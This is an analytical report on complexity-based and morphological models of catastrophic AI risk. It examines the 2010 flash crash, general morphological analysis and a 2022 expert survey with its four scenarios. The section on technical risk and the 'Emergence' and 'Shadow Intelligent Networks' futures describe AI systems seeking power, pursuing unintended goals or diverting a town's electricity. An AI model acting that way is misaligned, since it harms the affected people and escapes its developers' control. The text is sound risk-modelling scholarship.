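# Hierarchical complex-systems models of catastrophic AI risk and alternative futures

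## Levels, feedback and alternative futures

Hierarchical complex-systems models of catastrophic AI risk describe how an AI disaster could arise from interactions between several levels: the machines, the firms that build and run them, the states that regulate or compete over them, and the international order those states make up. Researchers use these models mostly for alternative futures analysis, which means laying out several plausible futures and testing plans against each, without predicting which will occur. The central example is a model with 14 dimensions in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). Experts rated the possible values of each dimension for likelihood and impact. Other researchers have used fault trees, simulated races between developers, or written narratives. Most of the vocabulary used in this work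 predates concern about AI.

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a complex system as a large number of parts "that interact in a non-simple way". Even someone who knows every part and every law by which the parts interact may find it hard to work out what the whole will do. Five properties account for much of this difficulty. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or dampens the first change. Nonlinearity means that the size of an effect is not proportional to the size of its cause. Emergence is a pattern in the whole that no single part has or intends. Tight coupling means that one event sets off the next too fast for anyone to intervene. History dependence means that the same change can have different effects depending on what happened before it.

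### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

All five properties appeared in US financial markets within about half an hour on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The details below come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

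It began at 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about Greek debt, when a mutual-fund group's algorithm started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm's only target was 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought the first batches and soon resold them, increasingly to each other. This reselling counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster, which gave the traders even more contracts to resell. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell about 3% in four minutes and another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

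The same fund group had sold on this scale once in the preceding year, and the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. This difference is weaker evidence of history dependence than the state of the order book, because the earlier sale was partly manual and used algorithms that took account of price and time. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, gave figures for the order book in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Standing offers to buy stood at about 100,000 contracts in the morning, which was more than the whole order, but fell to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later.

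At the level of the firm, many trading systems paused automatically once prices crossed preset limits. Staff then had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on wrong data, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right. Berman found it hard to believe that, with Procter & Gamble shares down 23%, the entire market could not muster about $25 million to buy them before they were down 36%. Each firm's caution made sense for that firm, but together the firms removed the buyers they all relied on.

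No participant had chosen what then happened to the market as a whole. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, had bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. As buyers withdrew, some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, but more than 20,000 trades, across over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values.

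A rule meant to keep markets orderly helped to produce the penny trades, because market makers posted stub quotes to meet their obligation to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered during the crash; an automatic five-second halt at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the slide in futures. In June the SEC approved five-minute pauses for large individual shares that moved 10% in five minutes, and it later banned stub quotes, as InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* records. SEC staff needed three months to assemble and analyse the share-market data for an event that was over in minutes.

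Modellers of AI catastrophe have no event to reconstruct and no equivalent of the order books used to study the flash crash. Even with those order books and months of interviews, the explanation of the crash did not stay settled. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation that included "spoofing", or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to Encyclopedia.pub, some of those orders were placed just before the crash, and a second flash crash occurred in August 2015, after the new rules had come in.

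Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems and their surroundings share these traits. Training error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, but the specific abilities a model gains are hard to predict. Algorithms that predict house prices influence the prices that later predictions use as input. A flaw in a foundation model, a general model on which many products run, can appear in all of them at once. Researchers have measured the smooth curve and observed some of the feedback loops. The cascades through water systems, finance and other infrastructure are mostly hypothetical, and they support these by analogy with power grids and markets.

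### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

The word "hierarchical" covers three different arrangements, and a diagram of stacked boxes can stand for any of them.

"Hierarchy" can mean three things here. The first is a set of nested categories. For example, takeoff speed, the pace at which AI might go from roughly human-level to far more capable, can be classified under "technological transitions" without implying that the broader category causes anything. The second is a chain of authority, in which a legislature constrains a regulator, the regulator a company, and the company its engineers, while reports travel back up. The third is scale. Traders make up firms and firms make up a market, so what happens at each level is the combined result of what happens at the level below.

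Confusing different kinds of hierarchy leads to bad inferences. The SEC has authority over the exchanges but is not made up of them, so adding up what exchanges do will not yield what the SEC does. Simon used the term broadly, for a system of subsystems that each contain further subsystems, with or without anyone in command. Kilian and colleagues call their model a hierarchical system of nested subsystems, which suggests a hierarchy of scale, but its working structure is a classification with three headings, the dimensions under them, and the possible values of each dimension.

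### Why layers need weak links

Splitting a system into levels helps only if an analyst can study one level without tracking everything in the others. Systems that allow this have a property Simon called near-decomposability, which means that interactions between parts are weaker than those within them, but not negligible. Each part therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others.

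His example was heat in a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Heat passes easily between cubicles and slowly through the walls between rooms. Suppose, for illustration, that temperature differences shrink exponentially at a rate of 1 per hour within a room and 0.01 per hour between rooms. After five hours, less than 1% of the difference within each room remains (e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007), but about 95% of the difference between rooms does (e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.95). Over those five hours, an engineer can treat each room separately. Over the following two weeks, the engineer can ignore the cubicles and track only each room's average temperature.

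Dividing AI risk into levels of scale relies on the same separation. A model can treat world politics as a single input to a laboratory's decisions, "tense" or "calm", as long as the laboratory responds to the general climate and not to each diplomatic exchange. Such boundaries can fail, as they did in the flash crash. Firms' algorithms reacted to one another within seconds, faster than staff inside any one firm could confer, so for those minutes the links between firms were at least as strong as the links within them. The regulator remained separate because new rules took weeks. Near-decomposability therefore depends on the time span and the conditions, and a model that has it in calm periods may lose it in the crisis it is meant to describe. Foundation models can also weaken the separation, because rival companies that build on the same model can have correlated failures, as Kolt and colleagues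 point out. A diagram with a separate box for each company will then understate the chance that they all fail together.

Simon conceded that complex systems without a hierarchy, if there are any important ones, may largely escape human understanding. This is a problem for modellers, because the layers they describe may reflect what analysts can understand rather than how the system is organised. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, recalled that the notion of hierarchy was challenged when researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations and societies. A pure classification avoids this problem, but only because it makes no claim about how a system changes.

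### Four classes of risk

Kilian and colleagues sort the medium- and long-term dangers of advanced AI into four classes. Misuse occurs when people use AI to cause harm, such as through faster cyberattacks or faked video. Accidents are unintended failures that can, in principle, be attributed to the system or its developer. Agential risk comes from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A small-scale precedent is a game-playing program that learns to collect points and neglects the purpose of the game. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions, and from how these shape AI in turn.

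The structural class goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly divided harms into misuse and accidents, which directed attention to a person who meant harm, or to a machine or engineer that went wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that some dangers have no such culprit, and pointed to nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. If states build AI into the systems around their nuclear command and each grows less sure that its deterrent would work, every government has more reason to act early in a crisis, even if the software performs as designed and no one misuses it. To find such dangers, an analyst has to ask how the technology changes incentives, for instance whether it sets safety against performance or makes a competition look winner-take-all.

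In practice the classes overlap, as Kilian and colleagues accept. The 2010 flash crash involved an ill-chosen selling rule, which resembles an accident, and an alleged manipulator, which would be misuse. It also involved firms that each had an incentive to leave the market at the same time, which fits the structural class. Assigning the crash to a single class is therefore not useful. Only the agential class doesn't apply, since the selling program did what its users had set it to do. The structural class most needs a model with levels, because the harm it describes lies in the relations between levels.

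### Forecasts, scenarios and risk estimates

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability so that people can score it against the outcome. A scenario is a coherent account of how things could go, with no claim that they will. A risk estimate combines the likelihood of a stated harm with its severity.

A forecast states how likely an event is, such as "There is a 5% chance that US share prices will fall and recover by 5% within an hour next year", while a scenario describes how it could happen, such as "A large seller arrives on a thin afternoon and the market makers withdraw". Multiplying the 5% by the $862 billion that InvestmentNews gives as the value briefly erased in 2010 yields about $43 billion. This is a poor risk estimate, since most of the money was back within minutes and somebody has to judge how much of the loss was harm. Adding detail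 makes a forecast less likely to come true but can make a scenario more useful. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full, but planners may learn more from it than from a vague story that is nearly certain.

Those who prefer scenarios usually appeal to deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to attach to its outcomes, or how to value them. Drawing a ball from an urn of known contents, by contrast, involves only ordinary uncertainty. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) notes that psychologists long studied human reasoning with tasks of that sort, and that critics doubt whether real problems reduce to them. He argues that large problems combine uncertainties that no one can resolve with a number of possible explanations and decisions that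 grows rapidly with the size of the problem. A fair reply is that anyone who commits money to one plan over another has implicitly weighed the futures, and might as well write the weights down. Scenario planners can answer that some plans do tolerably in every future considered, and that choosing such a plan depends less on the weights, though how much less depends on which futures they included.

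Kolt and colleagues want governments to be able to act early and at scale, adapt rules as information comes in, and accept lower thresholds of evidence where a risk can spread through connected systems. They argue that if harm doubles every week, waiting five weeks for better evidence multiplies it by 32, while the burden of five extra weeks of precautions often grows only in proportion to the time. The standard objection is that precaution forgoes the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit test, but they reply that the test can favor precaution when harm compounds. However, a regulator must first know that a given risk compounds, which may itself be deeply uncertain. As a guide, Kolt and colleagues suggest how closely the AI system connects with other systems, but they leave the actual thresholds to later work.

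Hierarchical complex-systems models of catastrophic AI risk differ so much in form that only basic questions apply to all of them. What are the levels, and are they categories, ranks or scales? What does the model calculate, if anything: a probability, an average of opinions, or a list of combinations that do not contradict each other? Which scenarios result, and did the calculation produce them or did the modelers write them first? What could show the model to be wrong? The last question concerns validation, which means checking a model against evidence that was not used to build it. Validation is hardest for scenarios because, unlike forecasts, they have no date by which they can be proved wrong. A critic has to look instead for conditions in the scenario that cannot hold together, or for a causal link that fails in cases where it can be observed.

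## The model of Kilian, Ventura and Bailey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, all at the National Intelligence University in the United States, built their model from the top down, dividing the development of advanced AI into three classes, the classes into 14 dimensions, and each dimension into three or four conditions. A dimension is a variable on which futures differ, such as the speed of AI progress, and a condition is one of its possible values, such as fast takeoff. Choosing one condition for every dimension produces a configuration, which outlines one possible future. The researchers drew the dimensions and conditions from AI research and consultations with specialists, so they reflect debates in the field in 2022.

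### Classes, dimensions and conditions

The class of technological transitions has six dimensions. The first, capability, ranges from systems that remain about as capable as those of 2022 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans in every domain and can then improve itself. The intermediate possibility is "AI ecology", a digital environment of many interacting systems that together reach human or superhuman ability. Kilian and colleagues adapted this concept from Eric Drexler's idea of Comprehensive AI Services.

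Takeoff lasts decades or longer in the slow condition. In the fast condition, it lasts minutes, hours or days, as a system at about human level redesigns itself into something far more powerful. Takeoff lasts months or years in both moderate conditions, which differ in whether anyone expects the change. A moderate uncontrolled takeoff surprises society and moves faster than its institutions can respond. In a moderate competitive takeoff, governments and companies expect rapid change and pursue it for advantage.

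Diffusion describes who has advanced AI when it arrives: one laboratory or government programme (centralised), leading companies in several countries (multipolar), or almost anyone with access to open-source software (decentralised). The timeline is the date by which a machine can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can. The paradigm is the kind of method that achieves this, and the accelerant is whatever suddenly speeds up progress towards it. One accelerant is compute overhang, which is existing computing power that a better algorithm could use far more efficiently.

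The socio-technical ecology class covers competition and danger. Race dynamics include an arms race between states and monopolisation, in which technology companies buy up rivals and talent until, at the extreme, no government can control them. Most of what the researchers call agential risk falls under a separate dimension for technical risk. The conditions in that dimension are a failure to give AI the right goals, power-seeking (also called influence-seeking), and inner misalignment, where a system trained for one goal learns to pursue another. The researchers illustrate inner misalignment with an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but humans pursue pleasure and avoid pain.

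Control covers technical safety methods, international governance and the safety standards that companies adopt. Kilian and colleagues also include two other dimensions, the actor that first develops advanced AI and the region where this happens, but their diagrams place both under socio-technical ecology, and they note that the two overlap with everything else. This inconsistency doesn't affect the results, because none of the calculations use the three classes.

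The table below lists every dimension and condition. For the conditions that matter most to the argument, it also gives the average expert ratings of impact and likelihood, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Class | Dimension | Conditions (impact / likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability and generality | low; moderate; AI ecology (– / 0.66); AGI (0.74 / 0.51) |
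| Technological transitions | Takeoff | slow (0.20 / 0.33); moderate uncontrolled (0.60 / 0.55); moderate competitive (0.50 / 0.55); fast (0.88 / 0.45) |
| Technological transitions | Diffusion | decentralised (0.40 / 0.49); multipolar (0.56 / 0.66); centralised (0.75 / 0.38) |
| Technological transitions | Timeline | under 20 years (0.78 / 0.42); 20–40 years (0.59 / 0.66); over 40 years (0.34 / 0.43) |
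| Technological transitions | Accelerant | compute overhang; new insight or architecture; embodiment or new data |
| Technological transitions | Paradigm | current; new; hybrid |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race (0.86 / 0.67) |
| Socio-technical ecology | Dominant risk class | misuse; failures (0.70 / 0.74); structural |
| Socio-technical ecology | Technical risk | goal alignment (0.70 / 0.74); power-seeking (0.84 / 0.65); inner alignment |
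| Control | Safety techniques | current techniques carry over; new techniques; custom technique for each system |
| Control | International governance | weak; moderate; strong |
| Control | Corporate safety governance | decreasing; moderate; strengthening |
| Control | Actor | coalition of states; single country; company or other institution; individual |
| Control | Region | US, Western Europe and allies; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America |

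Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which makes 46 conditions. Kilian and colleagues write of 47 and in places of 42, but their count of configurations fits only 46:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544.

A 47th condition would have raised the number of full configurations from 15 million to at least 18.9 million. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey call these configurations "scenario pairs", a term they also use for any two conditions taken together. Only the two-condition pairs enter the later calculations, and nobody rated or examined the full configurations.

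### From the four-box grid to general morphological analysis

Planners often draw up scenarios on a two-by-two grid. They pick the two uncertainties that seem to matter most, give each two values, and write one scenario for each box. For AI, the axes might be takeoff (fast or slow) and diffusion (one actor or many). Governance, the type of failure and the date of arrival are then left off the grid, and planners have to fill them in by judgement. A third axis would make eight boxes, and 14 axes with two values each would make 16,384.

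Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, associates the habit of writing four scenarios with a method that analysts at the oil company Shell developed in the 1970s. They separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. By 1972, for instance, they had concluded that demand for oil exceeded supply so far that only ten years of low economic growth could close the gap, so Shell could drop any scenario with stable, low prices. Johansen, who plans for the Norwegian armed forces, objects that the method depends on chains of cause and effect that start from visible trends. Wars, revolutions and accidents often have no such chain that anyone could trace beforehand, and very unlikely, disastrous cases tend to be left out, which is also a difficulty for people planning for AI catastrophe.

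Johansen's alternative, which Kilian and colleagues adopted, is general morphological analysis (GMA). An analyst lists all the configurations of a problem and removes those that contain incompatible conditions. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the method and promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. He used it to classify astronomical objects, to look for new kinds of jet and rocket engine, and to think through the law of space travel. According to *Morphological Analysis of Technologies using Multidimensional Scaling*, in 1969 Ayres described its use in technological forecasting.

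The modern form of GMA owes most to Tom Ritchey, formerly of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which began using computer support for GMA in 1995. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives a toy example in which five colours, five textures and three sizes make 75 configurations, such as "red, rough, large". His real example is the Swedish bomb-shelter programme, whose cost and purpose came into question when the Cold War ended. The full model had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 configurations. A policy cannot both give everyone the same quality of shelter and build shelters only in the largest cities, so the analyst can discard every configuration that combines the two.

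This step is the cross-consistency assessment, in which analysts judge, pair by pair, whether two conditions can hold together. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three grounds for excluding a pair. The two conditions may contradict each other by definition, as the shelter policies do. They may also conflict with what people know about the world. For example, a disaster plan cannot combine "earthquake" with "prevent the hazard from occurring", since nobody can yet prevent earthquakes. Finally, analysts may exclude a pair because they consider it wrong or unwise, but Ritchey wants them to leave such judgements until last, so that they settle what is possible before what is desirable. The assessment does not indicate cause or direction, unlike cross-impact balances, a related method that scores how strongly one condition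 promotes or hinders another.

The method is practical because it works with pairs of conditions. The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of conditions in all the dimensions, so it multiplies with each new dimension, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly. The AI model's 14 dimensions form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs of dimensions. Six of these join two four-condition dimensions and contain 16 pairs of conditions each, 40 join a four-condition dimension to a three-condition one and contain 12 each, and 45 join two three-condition dimensions and contain 9 each. The total is 96 + 480 + 405 = 981 pairs of conditions. At one minute each, an analyst would need about 16 hours to assess all the pairs, but nearly 29 years of continuous work to assess all the configurations.

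Low capability means that AI stays about as able as it was in 2022, which contradicts a timeline under 20 years, where machines can do most human cognitive tasks before 2040. Excluding this pair alone removes 1,259,712 configurations, or one in twelve. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, puts the typical reduction from a full assessment at 90% or even 99%, which would leave the AI model with between about 150,000 and 1.5 million configurations. Analysts can then explore "what if" questions by fixing one condition, such as fast takeoff, and seeing which kinds of governance are still possible.

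Johansen requires the conditions within a dimension to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that every future falls under exactly one. The AI model breaks this rule, and Kilian and colleagues accept that its conditions overlap. In the survey's definitions, the shortest timeline ends in 2040 and the middle one starts in 2035, so a machine that arrived in 2037 would satisfy both. Power-seeking and inner misalignment could also occur together. Ritchey allows several values in a dimension to hold at once, provided that the modeller treats the dimension that way. The technical-risk dimension would then have seven possible states (any one, two or all three of its conditions), and the total would be well above 15 million. The overlaps weaken the claim to have counted every possible future, though they matter little if the list is used as a checklist.

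Ritchey (2018), in *General morphological analysis as a basic scientific modelling method*, ranks GMA alongside system dynamics and Bayesian networks. That seems fair for structuring a problem. GMA is more limited for assessing risk, since it can rule out a future but cannot show how one would come about or how probable it is. Its conclusions are easy to trace, though, because the table of pairs records every exclusion and a critic can dispute them one at a time. Ritchey also gave identical tables to different groups and compared their judgements, mainly to show where and why they disagreed.

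### The survey of 2022

Kilian and colleagues developed scenarios from the structure in five steps. They collected expert ratings, checked pairs of conditions for consistency, studied the conditions as a network, sorted the pairs into clusters, and wrote a scenario for each cluster. Their main departure from ordinary GMA was to collect the ratings by survey. In ordinary GMA, one small group debates each judgement in person. They thought this suited fields with plenty of settled expertise, which AI risk lacked, and they wanted to capture a wider range of opinion.

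Kilian and colleagues approached university groups that study AI risk, technology companies with AI safety teams, organisations concerned with existential risk, published machine-learning researchers and risk analysts. They also recruited through online forums on AI alignment and at conferences such as Stanford's SERI conference of 2022. Respondents answered anonymously and rated their own expertise in two closing questions, so that the researchers could tell specialists from enthusiasts. The researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample and expect it to affect the futures. Self-selection may also have raised the ratings for dangers such as power-seeking, because people who read alignment forums already think the subject worth their time.

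For each condition, respondents judged how likely it was to occur and what overall impact it would have on society and security if it did. The likelihood scale came from a risk-management toolkit by the MITRE Corporation, and the researchers devised the impact scale themselves. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact. They suggest that impact was harder to judge because it required speculation and value judgements, which come more easily to policy analysts than to scientists.

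The instructions added to the difficulty. Kilian, then a graduate student, sought participants through a discussion forum post titled *AI Alternative Futures*. The post asked people to "rank" the conditions in each dimension from most to least plausible, and elsewhere to rank or score them. These are different tasks, because a ranking shows that a respondent finds multipolar diffusion more likely than centralised diffusion, but not whether she thinks either is likely. Kilian also offered separate short forms for likelihood and impact and told people they could skip any question. The two sets of ratings may therefore come from partly different people, and some averages may rest on fewer answers than the totals suggest.

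Kilian admitted in the call that the survey's impact section was especially vague and told respondents to choose the best or worst option available. Replying to a comment, he called the survey ambiguous and said he was learning "what NOT to do with surveys". It was his first survey, and he had about six months for the whole project. He hoped to run a second round with a workshop, where participants could have asked what a condition meant before rating it.

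Respondents gave fast takeoff, a sudden leap in ability, an impact of 0.88 but a likelihood of only 0.45, below both kinds of moderate takeoff. An arms race between states had almost the same impact (0.86) and a much higher likelihood (0.67). Power-seeking by AI systems was close behind at 0.84 and 0.65, which surprised the researchers. A hybrid paradigm, a new insight as the accelerant, and safety techniques that carry over to more advanced systems are less dramatic conditions, but all scored above 0.70 for likelihood.

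A likelihood rating is a score and need not behave like a probability. The ratings for the three timelines are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of three separate periods can't total more than 1. The ratings also reflect opinions from around 2022. Kilian and colleagues cite three models released that year as recent surprises: Google's language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

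### The consistency check

Kilian and colleagues next paired the conditions in a matrix that listed all of them along both sides. They removed inconsistent pairs (their example is a condition matched with itself), then averaged the two impact ratings and the two likelihood ratings for each remaining pair. For example, AGI has an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and moderate competitive takeoff has 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair gets an impact of 0.62 (which they round to 0.6) and a likelihood of 0.53. This averaged likelihood is not an estimate of the chance that both conditions occur.

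They report 1,120 pairs after the check, but the 46 conditions can form only 981 pairs across dimensions even if the check removes none. The most likely explanation is that the matrix had a fifteenth dimension. The survey definitions end with three superintelligence scenarios, and entries labelled "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) appear in the network results. Including those three scenarios gives 1,119 pairs across dimensions, one fewer than reported.

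If this reconstruction is right, the check removed almost only pairs from within the same dimension. It would have kept pairs such as low capability with human-level machines before 2040, and an arms race with strong international governance. Analysts using ordinary GMA would have debated both pairs and probably removed at least the first. The procedure would therefore have kept GMA's matrix but left out most of the step that makes the method useful, which is ruling out inconsistent pairs.

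### The correlation network

Kilian and colleagues next averaged the ratings of each dimension's conditions and measured how these averages correlated between dimensions. A correlation coefficient is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Most dimensions correlated positively, some almost perfectly: 0.994 for dominant risk class and technical risk, 0.993 for race dynamics and actor, and 0.991 for race dynamics and safety techniques. The strongest negative correlation was −0.9, between accelerants and international governance.

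All of these numbers describe survey answers. A correlation of 0.991 between race dynamics and safety techniques means that ratings of the two rose and fell together, but it does not show that an arms race would change how engineers make AI safe. Kilian and colleagues suggest that a change in one condition could affect another. They may well be right, but the evidence would have to come from outside the survey.

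They then treated the conditions as the nodes of a network and linked each pair whose correlation was above 0.6. They analysed this network with standard tools from network science. To see how these tools work, suppose that nodes A, B and C are all linked to one another, that D, E and F are too, and that a single link joins C to D. This example network has six nodes and seven links.

Community detection divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The modularity of a division is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were random but each node kept its number of links. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey used greedy modularity maximisation, which starts with every node in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most increases modularity, and stops when no merger would increase it. In the example, the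 algorithm ends with the groups ABC and DEF. Six of the seven links (0.857) lie inside a group, against 0.5 expected by chance, so the modularity is 0.357.

The algorithm found two communities in the survey data. One includes fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance, power-seeking, compute overhang, centralised diffusion and a timeline under 20 years. The other includes cooperation, strong governance, decentralised and multipolar diffusion and a timeline over 40 years. These closely resemble two schools of thought about AI, one expecting sudden and dangerous change and the other expecting gradual and more manageable change. Since the survey collected opinions, the communities may only reflect that respondents from each school answered consistently.

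Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two other nodes. In the example, anyone going from A or B to D, E or F has to pass through C, so C lies on six such routes and A on none. Kilian and colleagues found that four conditions connected their two clusters in this way: failures as the dominant risk, goal alignment, inner alignment, and the 20–40-year timeline. Ratings of these four correlated with ratings in both clusters. They consider this natural, because technical risk is central to AI safety and most respondents leaned towards the middle timeline.

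A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, and it is maximal if no other node is linked to every node in it. The maximal cliques in the example are ABC, DEF and CD. Kilian and colleagues report 14 cliques and 18 maximal cliques, which is impossible on the usual definition because every maximal clique is also a clique. They define the term more loosely, and it is unclear what they counted. Their broader observation that closely linked conditions often come from different dimensions does not depend on the exact numbers. The futures do not depend on them either, because the clustering that followed used only the averaged ratings.

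### Clustering and scenario writing

Kilian and colleagues sorted the pairs into futures using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and reassigns the points, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups.

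The points in this case were the 1,120 pairs, and each had two coordinates, its average impact and its average likelihood. The pair of AGI and competitive takeoff is at (0.62, 0.53). Multipolar diffusion with moderate uncontrolled takeoff is close by, at (0.58, 0.605), although the two pairs have no condition in common. Fast takeoff with centralised diffusion is further away, at (0.815, 0.415), and slow takeoff with a timeline over 40 years is much lower in impact, at (0.27, 0.38). The algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, without any information about what the conditions meant or whether the scenarios the pairs described were compatible.

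K-means requires the analyst to choose the number of groups, k, beforehand. Kilian and colleagues considered two to four groups suitable for detailed narratives and up to ten suitable for finer distinctions, and they chose four. Their method was meant to escape the four-box grid, and although it also produced four scenarios, each specifies a condition for many dimensions instead of two. A practical reason for choosing four is that decision makers can work systematically with four scenarios at most, according to the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, whom Johansen cites.

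In the last step, the researchers matched each condition to the cluster in which it scored highest and drew up a scorecard that aligned conditions with the four futures, which they named Balancing Act, Accelerating Change, Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence. They then wrote a narrative around each set of conditions. Much of the detail came from them rather than the algorithm. Balancing Act, for instance, opens with countries retreating from globalisation after the COVID-19 pandemic. The retreat matches the isolation condition under race dynamics, which respondents had rated, but the researchers added the pandemic themselves.

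## The four futures and what the figures support

Kilian and colleagues wrote their four futures as templates. Each one sets a condition for most of the dimensions and adds a short story that connects those conditions. The table lists the futures from lowest to highest impact, as the researchers do. The last column, added for this report, averages the published ratings of each future's conditions for capability, takeoff, diffusion and timeline, so that all four futures are compared on the same dimensions.

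| Future | Takeoff | Diffusion | Advanced AI arrives | Main risk | Researchers' verdict | Average impact / likelihood (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | slow | decentralised | after about 2062 | misuse, mainly cyberattacks | low impact, moderate likelihood | 0.34 / 0.38 |
| Accelerating Change | moderate competitive | multipolar | about 2042–2062 | structural | among the more plausible | 0.53 / 0.62 |
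| Shadow Intelligent Networks | moderate uncontrolled | multipolar, across wide networks | about 2042–2062 | goal alignment | low impact, moderate likelihood | 0.52 / 0.63 |
| Emergence | fast | centralised | before 2042 | power-seeking, inner misalignment, system failures | very high impact, somewhat unlikely | 0.79 / 0.44 |

In Balancing Act, countries turn inward after the pandemic and the big technology companies lose their lead in innovation. Less cooperation brings sporadic conflict and more complex cyberattacks, so governments focus on balancing cyber offence against defence. The companies do less basic research, and networks of scientists try other approaches online. An individual or a small group eventually finds a promising new paradigm, perhaps through quantum machine learning, but it takes decades to mature. The scenario depends on international tension slowing AI down, whereas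 in Emergence the same kind of tension speeds it up, and the ratings don't show which effect would be stronger.

In Accelerating Change, harm builds up without a dramatic failure. Western technology giants buy up one industry after another, power moves from states to corporations, and AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Kilian and colleagues think this kind of harm is already visible in recommendation algorithms, whose small, steady nudges may alter what people buy and believe over many years. In this scenario, embodiment (giving AI a real or simulated body) triggers rapid progress, and safety standards improve despite the geopolitical climate. The researchers concede that such combinations are less intuitive, but count them as a benefit of the method because other scenario sets rarely include them.

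Shadow Intelligent Networks develops Drexler's idea of many limited AI services. In this scenario, researchers discover that general ability can arise from machines communicating across networks, such as the smart grids that were being planned in 2022. The danger is that communities of agents organise themselves around goals nobody intended. The paper's discussion of power-seeking includes Joseph Carlsmith's example of the kind of failure this might involve, in which an AI system that manages electricity for two towns diverts power from a third because that serves its objective. The scenario describes its agents as "low-capability", although the survey defined an AI ecology as reaching human and superhuman ability in several domains. It also relies on safety techniques that carry over to more advanced systems. The likelihood rating for these techniques is above 0.70 in the narrative but 0.42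 in the full list of ratings.

Emergence starts with an arms race. A state outside the West declares AI a strategic asset and either nationalises its leading companies or ties them to the military. Development is expensive and secret, so it stays in one place. The current paradigm keeps improving until an algorithm suddenly makes far better use of existing computers, sharply increasing the system's abilities. The system then seeks power or fails in ways its developers cannot detect beforehand. As evidence for power-seeking, Kilian and colleagues cite an experiment OpenAI published in 2019, in which teams of simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned without instruction to hoard objects, build shelters and use ramps. The experiment shows that a system can learn to collect resources to reach a goal. It is much weaker evidence that a system would do so against its developers' wishes, since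 hoarding was a legitimate way to win the game.

### Ratings, pairs and probabilities

The sums, averages and bounds that follow are recalculations from the published ratings and do not appear in Kilian and colleagues' paper.

The three timeline ratings (0.42, 0.66 and 0.43) total 1.51, which is too high for them to be probabilities. The survey's date bands overlap only in roughly 2035–2040 and 2062–2070, which is far too little to explain the excess. If all three ratings were probabilities, those 13 or so years would have to account for at least 51% of the total probability, leaving an implausible 15% or less for the 22 years in the middle.

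The ratings add up to more than 1 in all 14 dimensions, with totals between 1.36 (international governance) and 2.16 (race dynamics). The average rating across all 46 conditions is 0.54. The researchers told respondents to judge every condition independently, and respondents seem to have scored each one around the middle of the scale, whatever they gave its rivals. Dividing the timeline ratings by their total of 1.51 gives 28%, 44% and 28%, but this assumes that respondents had probabilities in mind and inflated them all by the same factor. Kilian and colleagues sometimes encourage reading the ratings as probabilities by writing them as percentages and describing the middle timeline as having "almost 70 percent probability".

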